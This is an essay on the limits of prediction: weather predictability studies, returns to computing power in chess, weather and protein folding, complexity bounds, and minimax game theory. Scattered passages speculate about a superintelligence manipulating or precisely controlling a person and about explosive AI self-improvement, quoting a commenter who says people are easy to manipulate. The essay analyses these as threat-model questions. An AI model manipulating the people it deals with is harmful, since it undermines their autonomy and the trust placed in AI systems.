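Nobody can observe the atmosphere perfectly, so researchers study how fast small errors grow by starting a model from two slightly different states and watching the runs separate. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, did this using existing forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which had made them every day for up to ten days ahead. A two-day forecast made on Monday and a one-day forecast made on Tuesday both describe Wednesday, so they serve as two runs of one model from slightly different states. From such pairs over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, Lorenz estimated that small errors double in about 2.4 days.

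The gap between the forecasts and the real weather grew about twice as fast as the gap between pairs of forecasts. Faults in the model caused the difference, which Lorenz used to estimate how much a better model could improve forecasts. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. This has roughly happened, as the range of useful forecasts rose from about 7 days to about 10 over the three decades before 2019.

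Lorenz also noticed that estimates of the doubling time had fallen as models became more realistic, from five days in 1966 to three in 1969. He thought the estimates could keep falling, in which case forecasts would improve with better models while the estimated room for further improvement shrank.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested the limit with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. The team ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The ten starting states for each date differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the observations. The team then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large. The first set of forecasts became as different from one another as randomly chosen weather states after 10–12 days, and the second set after 14–15 days.

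From these curves, Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's starting error by 20% would extend the forecast by about one day, cutting it by half would add two days, and cutting it by 90% would add three to five. They expected further cuts to add only hours or even minutes. Features under 1,000 kilometres across can be predicted less than 10 days ahead, and those under 200 kilometres less than 3 days ahead.

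Their results fit an equation that joins the horizon formula to Lorenz's argument. If *ε* is the error as a share of its maximum,

d*ε*/d*t* = (*aε* + *b*)(1 − *ε*).

The *a* term is ordinary exponential growth. The *b* term stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales, even when the forecast starts from a nearly perfect state. The factor 1 − *ε* makes growth stop at the maximum. While the error is still small, the time it takes to grow from *δ* to *Δ* is

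*T* = (1/*a*) ln[(*aΔ* + *b*)/(*aδ* + *b*)].

If *b* is zero, this reduces to the horizon formula. A positive *b* keeps the time finite even when *δ* is zero. The table uses made-up values, with a doubling time of 1.5 days and a tolerable error 100 times today's starting error. In the last column, *b* adds error at the same rate as *a* would if the starting error were a tenth of today's.

| Starting error (today = 1) | Useful days, chaos only | Useful days, with errors from small scales |
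|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 19.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.001 | 24.9 | 14.9 |
| 0 | no limit | 15.0 |

The first tenfold improvement adds nearly four days in the last column, the second adds a little over one, and all later improvements together add about a quarter of a day.

Zhang and colleagues compared model runs with each other, so the limit they found applies to the real atmosphere only if the model simulates error growth correctly. A single pair of runs with an American 3-kilometre model showed similar error growth, which is some reassurance, although both models rest on the same physical theory.

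### Starting states found with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) use GraphCast, an AI weather model, to dispute the two-week limit. GraphCast learned from weather records for 1979–2015 to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input.

Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast for a past date and compared it with the actual weather. They traced the errors back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced them. They then made those changes, reran the forecast, and repeated the process many times while lengthening the period it covered. They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, fitting each starting state to the following 14 days of weather. The mean squared error at day 10 fell by 86% on average, and by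 at least 77% in every case.

For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, a correlation of 0.6 with the actual weather pattern, those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they kept some detectable skill for 33. To fit periods this long, Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, because the changes to the starting state had become too small for 32-bit numbers to represent. This is expected from the horizon formula, since every extra stretch of forecast needs more digits.

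No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the very weather being predicted. The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather kept an advantage over ordinary ones until about day 30. A forecast started on day 14 should also keep some skill for about two weeks, so this extra skill doesn't by itself contradict the usual limit.

The fitted states might also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. At day 4 the states reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and they made some of its forecasts worse. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting times and leaves out some of its variables. Even so, much of GraphCast's improvement seems to come from offsetting its own faults rather than from a more accurate estimate of the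 atmosphere.

The corrections probably fix some real errors in the standard records. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that the records make this circulation too weak. A forecaster could apply the average correction in advance, but it reduces the error by only 1–2%. Most of the benefit came from corrections specific to the day, which largely faded within a day or two. A more capable forecaster would have to find those corrections without seeing the future, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can.

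### Whether AI models contain the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), gave six AI models starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. For comparison, they ran a conventional physics model from the same date, 26 June 2021. In the most detailed version of the physics model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. The differences then spread to larger scales.

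None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. Each cut in their starting error added the same amount of extra time, as in the "chaos only" column of the table, which would mean that forecasts could reach any distance ahead. The limits that other models showed came from numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. GraphCast's apparent limit was about 15 days on one kind of chip and 17 on the other.

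Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data, which contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test. Those errors hide the rapid growth of tiny ones. The failure probably does little harm to everyday forecasts, which start with large errors. But a model trained on such data can't show that the atmosphere lacks the butterfly effect.

Vonich and Hakim read the evidence the other way. They think errors on small scales may affect large ones only weakly, and that it may be correct for AI models to ignore them. They point out that they tested GraphCast's forecasts against real weather, while the usual estimate of the limit comes from comparing model runs with each other. This is a fair point, because nobody has observed the real atmosphere from two starting states that differ by only a thousandth of today's error. But they chose GraphCast's starting states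 after seeing the outcome. Each contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers, enough to compensate for some of the effects of clouds and eddies that GraphCast can't represent. Vonich and Hakim reply that these numbers amount to only 1.6% of the values the forecast had to match. That percentage understates how much freedom they had, because the weather at one time closely resembles the weather six hours later, so the values aren't independent.

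The physics currently favours Selz and Craig's view, but not conclusively. The atmosphere's energy falls off with *p* near 3 on large scales and near 5/3 below about 400 kilometres, and Lorenz's series converges on those smaller scales. The best test would be to find starting states like Vonich and Hakim's without using later weather data, then measure how long forecasts from them stay accurate.

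### Why the estimates run from 12 to 129 days

The longest estimate puts the upper limit at 129 days, give or take 7, and does not depend on how errors grow. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes the reasoning behind it, which comes from Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. They start with a sealed atmosphere that follows exact laws. Someone who knew its state perfectly could predict it forever. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, which brings in unpredictable quantum noise that gradually replaces the information in the starting state. Zhang and Toth argue that no predictability can survive once incoming sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere.

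| Work | Days | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Selz and Craig | 12–13 | When nearly identical runs of a physics model reach a quarter of their maximum difference in energy |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14–15 | When runs with a tenth of today's starting error become as different as random weather |
| Vonich and Hakim | 27.5–33 | How long GraphCast can track real weather from a starting state fitted afterwards |
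| Physics World | 129 | How long information about the starting state could survive the turnover of energy |

The two lowest figures differ partly because Selz and Craig counted a forecast as failed at a smaller error. The 129-day figure is compatible with both because it is an upper limit that ignores errors that could ruin a forecast much sooner. Vonich and Hakim's result conflicts with the low figures only if finding a starting state whose forecast tracks the weather for a month shows that small-scale errors have little effect, which is disputed.

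The two-week limit on weather prediction is less certain than its long history suggests. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of the early research, traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an error-doubling time of five days. An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks, while one that doubles every 1.5 days grows about 650-fold. Old and new estimates may therefore agree partly by coincidence. Lorenz suggested a limit of "perhaps three weeks" and was reluctant to name a maximum because his assumptions were hard to defend.

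The dispute matters less for the next round of improvements. Selz and Craig's physics model predicted steadily further ahead as its starting error fell to a tenth of today's level, and the gains shrank only after that. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that large-scale errors may often set the limit on regional forecasts. Model faults also add error, and Orrell argues that they add more than the starting error does when researchers measure error by total energy. Forecasters can therefore still gain several days through better models, methods and observations before they reach the range where the estimates disagree.

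### From chaos to ceilings on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, use chaos to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that even an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would do them badly. They distinguish such tasks from easy ones like noughts and crosses, where people already play almost perfectly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially.
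2. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, calculations have rounding errors, and quantum mechanics rules out exact knowledge of every particle.
3. After a finite time, therefore, no reasoner can predict in detail what the system will do.
4. Intelligence is much less useful where it can't improve predictions and plan around them.
5. Some of the systems people care about are chaotic, possibly including the human brain.
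6. Returns to intelligence therefore diminish in those systems, and in some of them the ceiling is low.

The argument is strong where it concerns the limit on detailed prediction, and that part doesn't depend on Lorenz's fixed limit. If errors double every 1.5 days, a ten-billion-fold improvement in precision, roughly the step from a metre to the width of an atom, would add only about 50 days.

The claim about brains is weaker. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or regularly, and Heninger and Johnson call it an unsolved question whether chaos amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely over a long time. One commenter on their essay replied that people are easy to manipulate and that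 many ordinary people are already good at it. A manipulator can succeed by making one choice more likely, without predicting the victim's exact thoughts.

Most objections are to the inference that intelligence is less useful because chaotic systems are hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson partly concede this, noting that a chaotic system's statistics may still be predictable when its details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a town on a given day next year, but the town's records show how often it rains in that month, which is all an engineer needs to design its drains. Some slower patterns, such as those linked to the Pacific warming called El Niño, also allow forecasts more than a month ahead.

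Capacity can also help forecasters judge how far to trust a forecast. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. Palmer explains that the runs stay close together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and spread apart when it isn't. The share of runs that produce a flood gives a probability of flooding. Relief agencies now choose a threshold in advance and send supplies when the probability passes it.

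Some chaotic systems settle into different long-run patterns depending on how they start, and in others the statistics drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson argue that even the statistics can be impossible to forecast in these cases, though a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed.

### Doing without a long forecast

Other replies point out that an agent can often achieve its aim without detailed predictions. People handle unpredictable weather partly by building roofs that work in any weather. Another commenter suggested asking a superintelligent adviser for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, instead of asking it to predict them. Greater cognitive capacity may still help a lot, because finding a robust plan can itself be hard.

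Heninger and Johnson's pinball example illustrates this. Suppose each bounce off a bumper multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by ten. A player who knows the position to within a hundredth of a millimetre can follow the ball to within a centimetre for three bounces, and measuring it ten times more precisely would add only one more bounce. Skilled players score far more than beginners without being able to predict a long run of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

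Catching the ball also removes the error that has built up since the last shot. The same method works in any chaotic system that an agent can repeatedly measure and push. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days and an operator wants to keep the system near a target for 30 days. If she can act only at the start, the error will double 20 times, so her initial error must be about a million times smaller than the error she can accept at the end. If she can measure and correct every 1.5 days, she only has to halve the error each time. Chaos also helps her make these corrections, because small pushes have large effects.

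Control of this kind still depends on prediction, since the operator must predict the system at least as far ahead as her next correction. It also depends on access to the system and the power to change its course, which more cognitive capacity doesn't provide. Nobody can yet steer the weather this way, and in a chaotic system the effect of past corrections fades once the operator loses access. Someone who must choose a date for an outdoor wedding six months ahead can't use repeated corrections, but she can pick a dry month and hire a tent.

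The operator's task is also much harder if someone opposes her. As one commenter argued, a rival who checks and corrects the system more often can cancel her pushes with much less intelligence than she has. A rival can also base decisions on random numbers that she can't predict, which keeps her small pushes from building up into control over the rival's actions.

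## What more computing power has bought in measured tasks

Extra capacity must eventually stop helping, as the limits on weather prediction show, but we can see from records of the past few decades how much it has helped so far. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects such records for five tasks. For each task, it plots performance against the logarithm of computing power and fits a straight line. On that line, every tenfold increase in computing power goes with the same improvement in performance.

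| Task | Measure of performance | Improvement per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of programs, 1957–2019 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating of programs since 1990 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Average error of 3-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

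The average error of three-day forecasts from NOAA, the American weather agency, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew about tenfold every five and a half years, so this improvement took about eight tenfold increases. If the agency had started with one computer, the first increase would have added nine more and the eighth would have added 90 million, yet each would have reduced the error by about a third of a degree on average.

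There is much less evidence for proteins and oil. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting protein structures, but could work out the computing power for only five systems. They also planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two because they had too few data points and one because its figures were implausible. For BP, they estimated that drilling became harder by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out, while growth in computing added about 10 points a year. Both trends rose steadily over the same period, which makes their effects very hard to separate, so the figure of 43 points could be far off.

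### What 242 Elo points mean

Elo ratings measure how well players score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

When *D* is 242, 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup> is about 0.25 and *E* is about 0.80, so a program with ten times the computing power of an earlier one would typically score 80% against it. The table extends this to larger advantages, assuming the straight line continues.

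| Computing power (original = 1) | Rating advantage | Expected score against the original | Expected score against a program with a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 242 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 94% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 98.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 99.6% | 80% |

Gains against the original program soon run out because the score can't exceed 100%. Each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain against a rival with a tenth as much, provided that the rival doesn't upgrade too. The gain per computer falls steeply in both cases.

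Thompson and colleagues contrast their straight lines with the power laws that economists usually assume, in which output grows as some power of the input. For chess and Go, this contrast comes from the rating scale. When two players' ratings differ by *D*, the ratio of points won to points lost is 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>, so Elo is a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in computing multiplies that ratio by four, and a hundredfold increase by 16. The ratio therefore grows as computing raised to the power 0.6, which is an ordinary power law with diminishing returns. The weather result doesn't have this ambiguity, because degrees are not a logarithmic scale.

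### Draws between strong players

In 2017 the chess program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading engine. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a rating advantage of only 100 points.

Draws become more common as players improve. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports that when Stockfish played against itself at limited strength, 1.1% of games ended in draws at a nominal rating of 1320, 12.8% at 2000 and 16.2% at 2500. People who test engines use the rule of thumb that doubling the computing power adds about 300 rating points when an engine has very little of it, about 70 in normal use, and about 30 after some ten doublings. The exact figures vary between engines.

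Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If so, even a player with unlimited computing power can't score more than 50% against a perfect opponent, and the straight line for chess must eventually flatten. More computing power will then gain a player fewer extra points, though someone who uses the engine to analyse positions may still benefit from better moves that no longer change the results.

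To win from a drawn position, a player needs the opponent to make a mistake, and calculating further doesn't always make that more likely. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a version of the engine Leela that, when starting without its queen, played better as it searched more positions, up to about 800 per move. Beyond that, it began to play like an engine in an ordinary game, which works less well when a queen down, probably because a deep search assumes strong replies that a human opponent often wouldn't find. With a search method designed for odds games, the engine won 58% of its test games instead of 35%, using similar computing power.

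### Computing power or better methods

The last column of the first table shows how closely performance followed computing power, but more computing power may not have caused the improvement. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellites or the models' equations, would therefore fit the forecast errors about as well.

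A stricter test is whether performance improved more when computing power increased more. When Thompson and colleagues tested this, the gain in chess fell from 242 points to 93, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. The result for Go weakened less, with a gain of 209 points and 24% of the variation explained. For weather, they found a clear relationship only in the three-day forecasts. This test may miss some of the benefit of computing power, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

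Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation mainly on engineering trials. For instance, a weather service can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. These trials are good evidence that more computing power helps, but they can't show how much of the historical improvement it caused.

In one experiment, Rosetta's developers gave the program, which predicts protein structures, more computing power without changing its method. Each tenfold increase raised the score by between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100, according to the regression table in Thompson and colleagues' appendix. (Their text describes the gains as 3–8%, which doesn't match the table.) The historical comparison gave 6.7 points, so better methods probably account for most of that figure.

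On the hardest proteins, Rosetta's score started at about 32 and rose by 0.3 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, it would have needed nearly 200 tenfold increases to reach a score close to 90, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did in 2020. AlphaFold 2 used a neural network that had learned from protein structures determined in laboratories. It is also one of the five systems behind the figure of 6.7 points, so that figure partly reflects a new method.

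AI models have since broken the link between computing power and accuracy in weather forecasting too. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute on a single specialised chip, while a conventional model of similar accuracy takes about an hour on a supercomputer. But GraphCast first needed weeks of training, and it learned from weather records that conventional models had helped to reconstruct. Its speed therefore depends partly on decades of earlier observation and computing.

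Chess programmers have gained as much from better methods as from faster machines. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, limited Stockfish 8 to the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. Its rating fell from 3,400 to about 3,000, which was still better than any human player. In 1997, IBM had needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had improved play as much as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power would have. The next large improvement was Stockfish 12, which used a small neural network to evaluate positions and was rated about 130 points higher than its predecessor. By the historical trend, gaining that many points from hardware would have taken about 3.4 times as much computing power.

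Returns tend to diminish while the method stays the same. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that learned by playing against itself until its progress slowed. More training might have added tens of points, but its developers thought that catching up with Stockfish 13, which was about 400 points ahead, would probably require a different training method, such as using a much larger network. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes a similar pattern in language models, using OpenAI's chart for its o1 model. Accuracy on a mathematics exam for strong high-school students rises steadily only when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which means that each similar gain required multiplying the computing power. This was true of computing used both to train the model and to answer the questions.

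Cognitive capacity includes better methods as well as more computation, so its returns are higher than those to computing power alone. The difference is hard to measure because AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast also relied on large amounts of data, and because nobody can predict how much thinking the next good method will take.

### Whether designing machines is like playing chess

In a 2018 post on Princeton's CITP Blog, the computer scientist Edward Felten used computer chess to question whether AI could improve itself explosively. He noted that chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten supposed that intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional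 to log *I*. Intelligence after time *T* is then roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth.

This result depends on how much an improvement in design skill achieves. In Felten's equation, a given level of skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. If it adds a fixed *percentage* instead, the growth rate is proportional to *I* log *I*. The designer's skill still rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, as in chess, but log *I* grows exponentially, so intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Engineers have historically improved computers by a percentage each year, which favours the second version. But they have needed more and more researchers to keep up that pace, which favours slower growth. The chess record doesn't show which is right, and Felten says only that he finds chess-like returns very plausible.

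In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern replies to a similar argument by the author Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

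Gwern also argues that formulas for how difficulty grows ignore constant factors, such as how long each step takes, even though specialised chips and careful programming can make a program many times faster. By the chess trend, a program that runs a thousand times faster gains 726 points. That is a very large advantage, but it is a one-time gain and doesn't make the next tenfold increase any more valuable.

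An intelligent agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every large set of cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would hardly notice the difference. A warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor instead of building a robot that sees as well as a person.

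Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can decide contests. By his calculation, a chess engine that wins 94% of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The increase is larger for narrower advantages. By the chess trend, an engine with twice the computing power has an expected score of about 60%. If no games are drawn, a player with a 60% chance of winning each game wins 68% of five-game matches and 98% of 101-game matches.

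These replies work well against the claim that steep computing requirements will keep AI from being much more capable than people. They are weaker against Felten's argument, which is about how fast AI could improve, not how much its advantage would matter. Even if a machine gained less from each further improvement, it could still win nearly every match against people.

### A proven limit on cleverness

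Felten said the question about machine design belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps a task requires. For a few exactly defined tasks, theorists can prove that every method needs at least a certain number of steps.

One such task is the Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies in a recorded signal and is used in mobile phones and medical scanners. For a signal of *n* samples, the obvious method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations, or a trillion when *n* is a million. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, a method that takes about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* operations, or 20 million for the same signal, which is about 50,000 times fewer.

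In November 2026 OpenAI proved how much further such savings can go. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof concerns linear circuits, in which each operation adds two available values after multiplying each by a constant. The minimum number of operations is about *n*√(log *n*), apart from constants and very small extra powers of the logarithm. The largest possible saving over the fast Fourier transform is therefore

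*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* / (*n*√(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)) = √(log<sub>2</sub> *n*).

For a million samples, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20, so all further ideas combined can save at most a factor of about 4.5, whereas one earlier idea saved a factor of 50,000. The possible saving grows so slowly with the size of the signal that it reaches a factor of ten only at about 10<sup>30</sup> samples.

Gwern's replies apply here too. The theorem limits the number of operations but not how fast a computer performs them. Someone who needs the strength of only one frequency can also calculate it in about *n* steps. Maier expects very little to change in practice, because moving data takes most of the running time and the proof doesn't count it.

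Before such proofs existed, experts often misjudged where the limits were. Harvey (2026) recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that mathematicians widely believed *n* log *n* was the fastest possible time for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers, until OpenAI published a slightly faster method in October 2026. Experts were too optimistic about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Many computer scientists were confident that a good enough method could multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices in close to *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved the true exponent is 9/4.

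## What equilibrium play guarantees against a cleverer opponent

In 1928 John von Neumann proved a theorem that limits how much anyone can gain by outthinking an opponent. It covers zero-sum games with two players and a finite list of actions for each. Let *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the amount Anna wins when she chooses action *i* and Ben chooses action *j*. If she mixes her actions with probabilities *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and he mixes his with probabilities *y*<sub>*j*</sub>, her average payoff is

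*u*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*A*<sub>*ij*</sub>*y*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. According to the minimax theorem,

max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

In the first expression, Anna commits to her probabilities and Ben, who knows them, picks the reply that is worst for her. In the second, Ben commits and Anna replies. A player who announces a single action in rock-paper-scissors loses every round, but announcing the right probabilities doesn't put her at a disadvantage. The number *v* is the value of the game.

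Anna could therefore publish her probabilities, and an opponent with unlimited intelligence and a perfect model of her still couldn't push her average below *v*. She only has to keep each random draw secret until both of them have moved. Thinking harder can help Ben only by preventing his own mistakes.

### The ceiling on exploiting a habit

Suppose Anna plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Ben's best response is again paper, which now earns him an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. If her moves are independent, even a perfect model of Anna can't raise that average. Over 1,000 rounds, Ben can expect to finish about 100 points ahead, with a standard deviation of about 26. He can discover her bias just by counting her moves.

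The exploitability of a strategy *x* is *v* − min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*), which here is 0.1. In repeated play, it depends on patterns in the moves as well as their frequencies. A player who rotates strictly through rock, paper and scissors also plays each a third of the time. An opponent who only counts moves would find nothing to exploit, but one who notices the rotation wins every round, so the exploitability is 1. Extra capacity helps when it uncovers such a pattern, until the predictor has found everything predictable in the opponent's play.

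Ben takes a risk when he exploits Anna. If he always plays paper and she notices, she can win every round by playing scissors. He could reduce the risk by playing paper with probability *w* and choosing evenly among the three moves the rest of the time. He would then gain 0.1*w* a round on average while her habit lasts, but an opponent who knew these probabilities could take *w* a round from him on average. For any *w* above zero, the possible loss is ten times the expected gain. If he always chooses evenly, his expected gain is zero against any opponent.

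### The rock-paper-scissors contests

Two programming contests organised by Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, showed that this safety means giving up points against weak opponents. In the announcement of the first, *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings 1999), he barred entrants from submitting a purely random player and told them they shouldn't want to, since it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". Every point one program wins is a point another loses, so the average score across all entrants is zero. A random player's expected score is also zero against each opponent, however weak. According to RPS Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, random play in that later online contest wins about half its matches, while the top entries win 80–90%.

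Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses and risks being exploited in return. Entrants who wanted to win had to play maximally. According to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*, Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the first contest in September 1999, and Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second in July 2000.

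Iocaine Powder used several simple methods to predict its opponent's next move. One found the last time the recent moves had occurred in the same order and predicted that the move that followed then would follow again. For each prediction, the program considered three replies: the move that beats the predicted one, the move that beats the opponent's counter to that reply, and the remaining move. Three are enough because further second-guessing leads back to the same moves. The program also applied each method to its own past moves to work out what an opponent might expect from it, which gave three more replies. It then used whichever combination of method and reply would have scored best so far.

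Entrants in 2000 could read Iocaine Powder's source code. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* describes the program Greenberg as a direct descendant of Iocaine Powder, but most of the others who borrowed the idea improved on it very little, and Iocaine Powder still came third. Membot, which had also won a side contest for very small programs, came fourth. So a well-chosen method needed little computing power to finish near the top, at least against the opponents of the time.

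These programs are still hard to beat by learning alone. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 contest entries to test both average winnings and exploitability. Several learning methods, one based on language models, found good counter-strategies to many entries but lost to the best ones.

Random play also had a weakness. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula, and the programmer Tim Dierks submitted a program that worked out the formula from the moves it had seen. It won every round against the supposedly optimal player. Billings congratulated him but kept the program out of the official event. The result doesn't contradict von Neumann's guarantee, which applies only when the opponent can't predict the draws.

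### Finding the safe strategy

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it is easy to guess that Anna should play each move a third of the time, because the three moves are alike. Suppose a win with rock now pays 2 and other wins still pay 1. If Anna keeps mixing evenly, Ben can play rock every time and average 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 a round. If she plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, his average payoffs are 2*s* − *p* from rock, *r* − *s* from paper and *p* − 2*r* from scissors. She is safe only if none of these is positive, which requires her to play paper half the time (*p* = 1/2) and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each (*r* = *s* = 1/4), even though a win with rock pays double.

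This calculation is a small linear program, a problem of maximising a quantity under conditions that contain no squares or products of the unknowns. For any two-player zero-sum game, the unknowns are Anna's probabilities and a number *g*. Her probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one, and she must average at least *g* against each of Ben's actions. The largest possible *g* is the value of the game.

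Computers can solve linear programs quickly. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, such methods have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial method, in which the number of steps depends only on the number of unknowns and conditions. A game with payoffs written to a million decimal places now needs no more steps than the same game with whole-number payoffs, though each step takes longer.

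On the same day, OpenAI proved that an older approach, the simplex method, can be slow in principle. The solutions allowed by a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, from February 2026, had described whether a reasonably short path always exists as the field's central open problem. OpenAI showed that such a path doesn't always exist. Huiberts points out that the proof has little practical importance, because the smallest solid it constructs has about 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions and real software uses tricks that the theorem doesn't cover.

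Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds a polynomial-time method for zero-sum games in which play moves between positions, partly by chance, and both players see everything. Seven weeks earlier, the best result for such games in Fortnow's list *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) was quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent in the running time grew slowly with the size of the problem.

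So finding a safe strategy takes a modest amount of computation relative to the size of the game, but some games are enormous. A strategy for chess has to specify a move in every position that could arise, and no computer can store the list. In games that large, the only practical option is to approximate a safe strategy.

### Regret

A program can approximate an equilibrium by playing against itself and learning from regret. Its regret for an action is how much more it would have won by playing that action in every past round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. Under a simple rule called regret matching, the program plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. After *T* rounds, its average regret per round is at most a constant divided by √*T*, whatever the opponent does.

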